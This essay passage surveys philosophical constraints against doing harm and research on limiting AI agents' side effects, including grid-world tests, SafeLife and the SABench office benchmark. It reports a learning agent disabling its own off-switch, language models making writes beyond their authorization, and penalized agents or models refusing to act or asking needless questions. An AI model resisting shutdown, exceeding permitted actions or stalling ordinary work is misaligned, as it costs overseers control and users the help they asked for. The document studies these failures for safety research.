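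The restricted constraint would also permit Foot's driver to run over the person on the path, since that death isn't a means of saving the five either. Chappell guesses that most non-consequentialists would want to forbid this. Nye objects that the restricted constraint can also make things worse. Suppose five people with organ failure can be saved either by removing a healthy person's organs or by driving over four people trapped in the road to deliver medicine. The restricted constraint forbids the first and permits the second, so three more people die.

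Chappell suspects that people's intuitions about doing harm mostly depend on how noticeable the victim is. A person on the path is harder to ignore than an unknown crash victim centuries from now. If that isn't a good enough reason to treat the two differently, the constraint is doubtful even for nearby victims.

### When nobody's risk goes up

The most promising reply is based on each person's prospects before the act. As far as anyone can tell, the trip is no more likely to harm any particular person in the distant future than to help them, and it benefits the driver. So nobody seems to have grounds to object in advance.

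MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is considering buying an ambulance whose computer stops it from braking for a pedestrian if running the pedestrian over would save more patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be the pedestrian or a patient, so buying the ambulance would improve everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong.

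Unruh (2023) defends a version of the reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. On this version, if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the earlier calculation, the deaths caused by the trip would then count as −1 each instead of −20. Driving and sitting still would both total zero, so the driver would be allowed to go and buy groceries.

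This doesn't excuse the small extra risk to pedestrians along the route. Unruh's thesis defends such risks on separate grounds. If people could use a car or an oven only when certain of harming nobody, they would have little control over their own lives, so they may impose small risks when a ban would be a heavy burden. This permission does not cover someone who enjoys dropping stones from a balcony. Unruh concludes that the permission does not by itself solve the paralysis problem.

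Unruh's test also depends on what counts as raising someone's risk. In the thesis's example, a poisoned coffee has a 50% chance of damaging the drinker's heart. Someone adds more poison, which raises the chance to 70%, and then an antidote that brings it back to 50%. If the antidote neutralizes the poison, Unruh thinks the constraint doesn't apply. If it protects the heart in some other way, Unruh is less sure but finds it plausible that the constraint does apply.

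Under a test that considers each kind of risk separately, the constraint still applies to Kamm's ambulance, which makes everyone safer overall but raises their risk of being run over. The constraint also applies to the AI that offsets a cancer cure by killing 1,000 random people in a city of a million. The cure lowers each resident's yearly risk of death by 0.001 and the killings raise it by 0.001, so a test of overall risk would show no increase. The trip's distant effects pass both tests, because nobody can name a kind of harm that they make more likely.

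Kowalczyk argues in *People in Suitcases* that combining constraints with the idea of acting in everyone's interest causes serious problems when people make several decisions over time. Suppose three people are locked in suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the track below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train from killing the other two and lower each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third. A test of overall risk permits the push. But once someone opens the suitcases, the push is certain to kill one particular person who would otherwise have lived, so the test forbids it. The test would forbid the push whoever was on the bridge, so a would-be rescuer has a reason not to look. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, thinks that non-consequentialists have no plausible reply.

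The test that separates kinds of risk does give a consistent answer. Pushing raises each person's risk of being pushed, from zero to one third, so the test forbids it both before and after the suitcases are open. The drawback is that the test forbids an act all three people would have wanted. The arms trader remains a problem for both versions, because the dictator will get the weapons anyway and so selling them doesn't raise any civilian's risk. Anyone who accepts Unruh's view needs some other reason to condemn the sale.

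### Living for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid their argument's conclusion. The argument weighs the short-term benefits of an act against its long-term harms, so it doesn't apply to acts meant to improve the whole long-term future, such as work to prevent an engineered pandemic. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Benefits that large could outweigh the harms.

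This escape would permit only acts that serve the long-term future. MacAskill and Mogensen write that a person's every movement would have to be "at the service of posterity". Southan notes in *Summary*, a guide to their paper, that the escape also assumes that no other way of living reliably produces enough benefit. Non-consequentialists would have to give up their common criticism that consequentialism demands too much. This doesn't bother MacAskill and Mogensen, because they never thought the criticism was strong.

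The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that the escape fails even if its premises are accepted, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes astronomical suffering more likely. If causing harm counts for much more than providing benefits, even a small chance of such suffering could outweigh the good. Work aimed directly at preventing it might avoid this objection.

Curran raises a different problem in *Longtermism and aggregation*. Many non-consequentialists doubt that tiny benefits to a huge number of people can outweigh one person's serious claim. Curran argues that plausible versions of this doubt conflict with the case for prioritizing the far future. The people who most need that case to avoid the conclusion that almost everything is forbidden may therefore be unable to accept it.

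### Harm compared with change

The strict rule forbids almost everything on far fewer assumptions than the paralysis argument needs. The rule forbids side changes, so a trip that changes which child is conceived breaks it, even if the new child makes everyone's life better. The paralysis argument assumes that harm counts for more than benefit, so someone can escape it by giving up that assumption, as Nye recommends. That wouldn't help with the strict rule, which already treats good and bad side changes alike.

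The strict rule also has no exception for large benefits, so MacAskill and Mogensen's solution can't be used. Preventing a pandemic would change the lives of everyone who would have died.

With a no-action baseline, the strict rule does treat acting and not acting differently. An agent that does nothing causes no side changes by definition, so there is no dispute about whether staying still causes harm. But this makes the earthquake case worse. A robot that had fallen on someone would have to stay there, because moving would change whether that person could breathe.

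Unruh's reply applies best here. Neither her test nor Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty counts against an act that changes who suffers without making anyone's suffering more likely in advance. The two differ when an effect is predictable and good. Their measure heavily penalizes a cure for cancer, but Unruh's test allows it, because the test counts only increases in someone's risk of harm. To use her test, however, a designer would have to specify what counts as harm.

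Limiting the rule to intended changes would permit most side effects, since few help the agent reach its goal. It would still forbid the electricity company's coding agent from loosening the safety thresholds, because that is how the agent reduces outages. But it would have allowed farmers to give their cattle the painkiller that killed India's vultures.

Exempting effects that pass through other people's choices is no safer here than in the case of the arms trader, because an agent could use the exemption to arrange for someone else to make a forbidden change.

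Another reply to the paralysis argument is that an act can't make people worse off if they wouldn't have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the trip also harms people who would have existed anyway, and that hundreds or thousands of years would probably pass before everyone affected owed their existence to the trip. The reply is irrelevant to the strict rule, because a change in who exists is a side change whether or not it makes anyone worse off.

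## AI agents in grid worlds and office software

AI researchers have tested limits on side effects in small simulated worlds, where they can record everything an agent does and rerun the same situation without the agent. Early tests used simple agents that moved around a grid. More recent tests use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to handle email, calendars and customer requests.

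### Penalizing changes in what the agent could do

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty requires a long list of variables that describe the world. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which needs no such list. This method penalizes an agent for changing how well it could do on goals other than its task.

The designer first picks some other goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a in situation s and then pursued only that goal. (Later rewards count slightly less.) Let ∅ stand for doing nothing, and R(s, a) for the reward from the task itself. The agent then maximizes

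R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

The fraction is the total change in the value of the agent's other options, divided by the total value of those options if the agent does nothing. The weight λ sets how much the fraction counts.

The idea is that damage usually interferes with many goals at once, as a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. So an action that barely affects a few random goals probably also spares whatever the designers cared about but forgot to mention. In one of the tests, five random goals were enough.

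The formula counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for clearing a room quickly, which breaks a vase, or 0.9 points for clearing it carefully. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on one other goal and 6 on another, for a total of 16. Clearing the room quickly changes these scores to 7 and 5, so the fraction is (3 + 1)/16 = 0.25. Clearing it carefully changes them to 9.5 and 6.3, so the fraction is (0.5 + 0.3)/16 = 0.05.

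| Weight λ | Quick way | Careful way | Doing nothing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0 | Clears the room and breaks the vase |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Clears the room carefully |
| 20 | −4 | −0.1 | 0 | Nothing |

Any weight between 0.5 and 18 gives the result the designer wants, but only because the robot has a careful way to do the task. If the quick way were the only one, the robot would break the vase at any weight below 4 and do nothing at any weight above 4. Adjusting the weight can't make an agent change one variable without the other if none of its available actions does that.

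In most of the grid tests, the agent earned one point for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. It could then achieve nothing on any other goal, so the fraction was 1 and finishing was worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the usual weight of λ = 0.67. At weights above 1 the agent never finished, and at very low weights it caused damage, such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner.

Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight until the agent does something useful, a method that Armstrong and Levinstein had doubted was safe.

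### Baselines and delayed effects

The agents faced five tests, in which they had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, undoing their own good work and interfering with something already under way. An agent with a perfect model of the grid passed all five when it compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

Other baselines failed in ways that earlier critics of low-impact rules had feared. In one test, the agent earned a point by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. One agent's baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It earned the point, then put the vase back on the belt, and the vase broke. Another agent, whose baseline was the starting state, stopped a passing pallet that it should have left alone.

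A version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the grid, disabled the off-switch. Suppose one of the other goals gives a point for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by 0.4%. Disabling the switch now lets the agent stay on forever, which is worth 250. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249. The penalty therefore counts a difference of only 1, even though disabling the switch saves the agent from being shut down. Comparing only one step ahead worked like a cut-off by causal distance and hid this effect, which was the most important one. Agents with a model avoided the problem by imagining several steps of doing nothing after each choice.

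### SafeLife

The first grids had only dozens of possible states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test from the Game of Life, a mathematical system in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead square comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live square dies if it has fewer than two or more than three.

These rules can turn a small change into a large one. A two-by-two block of live squares is stable, because each has three live neighbours. If an agent removes one and walks away, the gap has exactly three live neighbours and fills in again. But if the agent adds one live square beside the block and walks away, two of the block's squares have four live neighbours and die. The whole block disappears within four steps. Both actions would fall within a tolerance of one changed square.

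The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns none for green patterns, and the test measures how much it disturbs them. Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and do the same on a copy where the agent never acted. They compare how often each square is green in the two runs. Averaging before comparing mostly cancels out random reshuffling, as a penalty on predictable change also does.

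They also tried a simple penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty made agents somewhat safer but still far from safe, and under larger penalties they did nothing useful. On boards where some squares kept producing new life at random, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy the source, much like the robot that keeps cutting a growing tree.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. It used a single random goal, which a neural network generated by compressing each view of the board into one number. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained the same way but without a penalty.

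| Task | Reward | Side effects, relative to no penalty | How the simple penalty did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on an easy board | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns on a crowded board | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, but even less reward |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 11% higher | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

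The simple penalty protected green patterns well on the three boards where nothing changed by itself. It failed on the fourth, where the state kept changing whatever the agent did. Attainable utility preservation worked there because it penalizes changes roughly in proportion to how hard they are to reverse. For example, the agent receives almost no penalty for moving a crate that it can easily move back.

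The agent became more cautious when Turner and colleagues raised the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving. They also tested agents on their training boards, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more boards.

A more basic limit is that the method protects only the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't change how well it could achieve its other goals. An agent that treated cattle, and whose other goals all concerned cattle, could have wiped out India's vultures without a penalty.

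### Unauthorized changes in office software

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests something much closer to the strict rule. Its benchmark, SABench, gives a language model a simulated office with email, a calendar and tickets, which are records of problems for staff to handle. The model can read anything, but each write, meaning an action that changes a record, must be on the task's list of authorized writes. There are 18 kinds of write, such as forwarding an email, cancelling a meeting or closing a ticket.

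The only exception is that the model may mark an email as read if it also does something else with it, such as replying. Calendars and tickets have no exceptions.

In one task, the user asks the model to respond to a client's urgent complaint about a technical fault. The list authorizes only a reply to the client, but four of the eleven models also commented on an open ticket about the same complaint. An ordinary benchmark would record four successes, to which SABench adds four violations. Some users would probably have welcomed the comment, but SABench, like the strict rule, counts side changes whether they are good or bad.

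The eleven models each attempted 201 tasks, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write.

That last figure needs care because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. For example, the user asks the model to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two emails with the same subject. The model should ask which one the user means, so no writes are authorized and any write is a violation. The benchmark also counts the goal of every ambiguous task as met, whatever the model does. With clear requests only, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized write.

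Qwen 3.5 Plus made unauthorized writes in 25.9% of runs, compared with 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, at 88.1% and 87.6%, but their violation rates were 7.5% and 23.9%. None of the eleven models tested is still among the newest, so rates for current models may be quite different.

### Did linked records cause more violations?

Violations were about twice as common when a record was linked to others, such as an email in a thread, one meeting in a weekly series or a ticket about a customer's message. This looks like the pattern in the recommendation example, where causal links made it harder to change one variable alone. The last column of this table shows the rate for clear requests, calculated from the benchmark's published rates and task counts.

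| Situation of the record | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a thread, series or similar group | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Linked to records in another tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Visible to people outside the office | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Isolated | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Linked records had more violations than isolated ones only when requests were ambiguous. In those cases, models often guessed which of several related records the user meant instead of asking. The links may have made it harder for models to notice the ambiguity, but they don't seem to have made it hard to change one record alone.

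Even that is uncertain. The benchmark's designers made four or five tasks from each of 47 templates, so the 76.1% figure seems to be based on only two templates and the 62.2% figure on three. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes the difference between linked and isolated records as an association, not a causal effect.

### Why a nearly strict rule works here

SABench lacks most of the obstacles in earlier cases. Adding a comment to a ticket is a separate command that a model can choose not to issue, whereas the operator of a distillation column can't change a product's purity without changing some flow. The list authorizes the writes that the task needs, so the rule doesn't require the agent to leave its own controls unchanged. Only the model changes the records while it works, so nobody has to estimate a baseline. A program can replay the model's writes from the starting state and check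 each one against the list.

The rule also counts only the agent's own writes. If the reply to the client is so rude that the client cancels a contract, SABench doesn't count the lost contract. Stopping after one causal link makes the rule both easy to apply and incomplete. Under a similar rule, a farmer who had permission to give a cow a painkiller would have done nothing wrong, regardless of the drug's later effects.

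Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, partly account for later effects by labelling every tool in a simulated office according to whether people can undo what it does. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it, although the only change in the mailbox is one extra message. An agent must get the user's approval before any irreversible action. The size of a change in the database would be a poor guide to whether it can be undone, since moving a hundred messages to another folder is much easier to undo than sending one.

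*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tests looser versions of its rule. Forgiving more kinds of bookkeeping removed only 12 of 421 unauthorized writes and left the overall rate at 15.2%. Forgiving all extra changes to records the model already had permission to change lowered it to 13.3%. This is a kind of cut-off by distance, and it helps little because most of the unauthorized writes were to other records. Counting only writes that outsiders can see halved the rate to 7.6%. Most violations were therefore not slips that a small tolerance would excuse.

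The benchmark's list depends on someone's judgement. Three volunteers judged 106 writes without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. A majority gave a definite answer for 78, which matched the benchmark's for 72. The other six were writes that the benchmark forbade and the majority would have allowed. The remaining 28 writes had no clear majority. In a real office, nobody writes a list for each request, so the agent has to work out the limits of its permission from the request itself.

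### What caution costs

A model can avoid every violation by never writing anything, just as an agent in a grid world does when the weight is too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest violations, but it also asked the most unnecessary questions, on 17.3% of the clear tasks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested this trade-off by instructing three of the models to ask before writing to anyone outside the office or to a record that the user hadn't named. On 115 selected tasks, GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, while the share of goals it met fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Because the ambiguous tasks always count as met, the whole loss came from the 70 clear ones, where its success rate dropped from 93% to 66%. The other two models showed similar trade-offs. But SABench never lets the user answer a question, so some of these failures would only be delays in practice.

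Asking the models to list their planned writes before making them interfered less with their goals but also prevented fewer violations. With this instruction, GPT-5.4 met 91.3% of goals, and its violation rate fell to 13.0%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Penalizing only harm may sacrifice less useful help than discouraging all unrequested changes. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave AI agents the chance to help one another by editing shared files. A penalty for harming other teams cut the harmful share of that help from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks on which agents helped fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Harmless help therefore rose from about 43% of tasks to 54%, although someone first had to define what counted as harm to those teams.

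Following a rule can reduce task success even less when the rule names particular steps. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on simple tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for finishing broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for violations cut them to almost zero, and the success rate stayed high. On a harder benchmark, a penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the model rarely finished a task with or without it, so this result is weak evidence about how the penalty affects task success.

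### What AI developers' written rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In an earlier explanation of the document, *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects models working on their own to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and "accounting for the foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier aim of controlling side effects probably still applies.

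This approach sets firm boundaries that, like the Delaney Clause, apply no matter how useful an action would be. In other cases, the model has to judge which consequences it can foresee and how much they matter, rather than apply a strict rule or a tolerance with a set size. This leaves out chaotic effects, such as changes to next month's weather, and allows beneficial side changes. But two models given the same sentence could allow different changes, which a list of authorized writes would prevent.

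Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar document that it calls a constitution, written largely by Askell and Carlsmith. The first aim in its summary is for the models to be "broadly safe", which means "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" while the technology is still developing. This aim gives special protection to one variable that a task will rarely mention, people's ability to oversee and correct the AI, but does not limit side changes in general. The off-switch test had checked for the same protection in a grid world.
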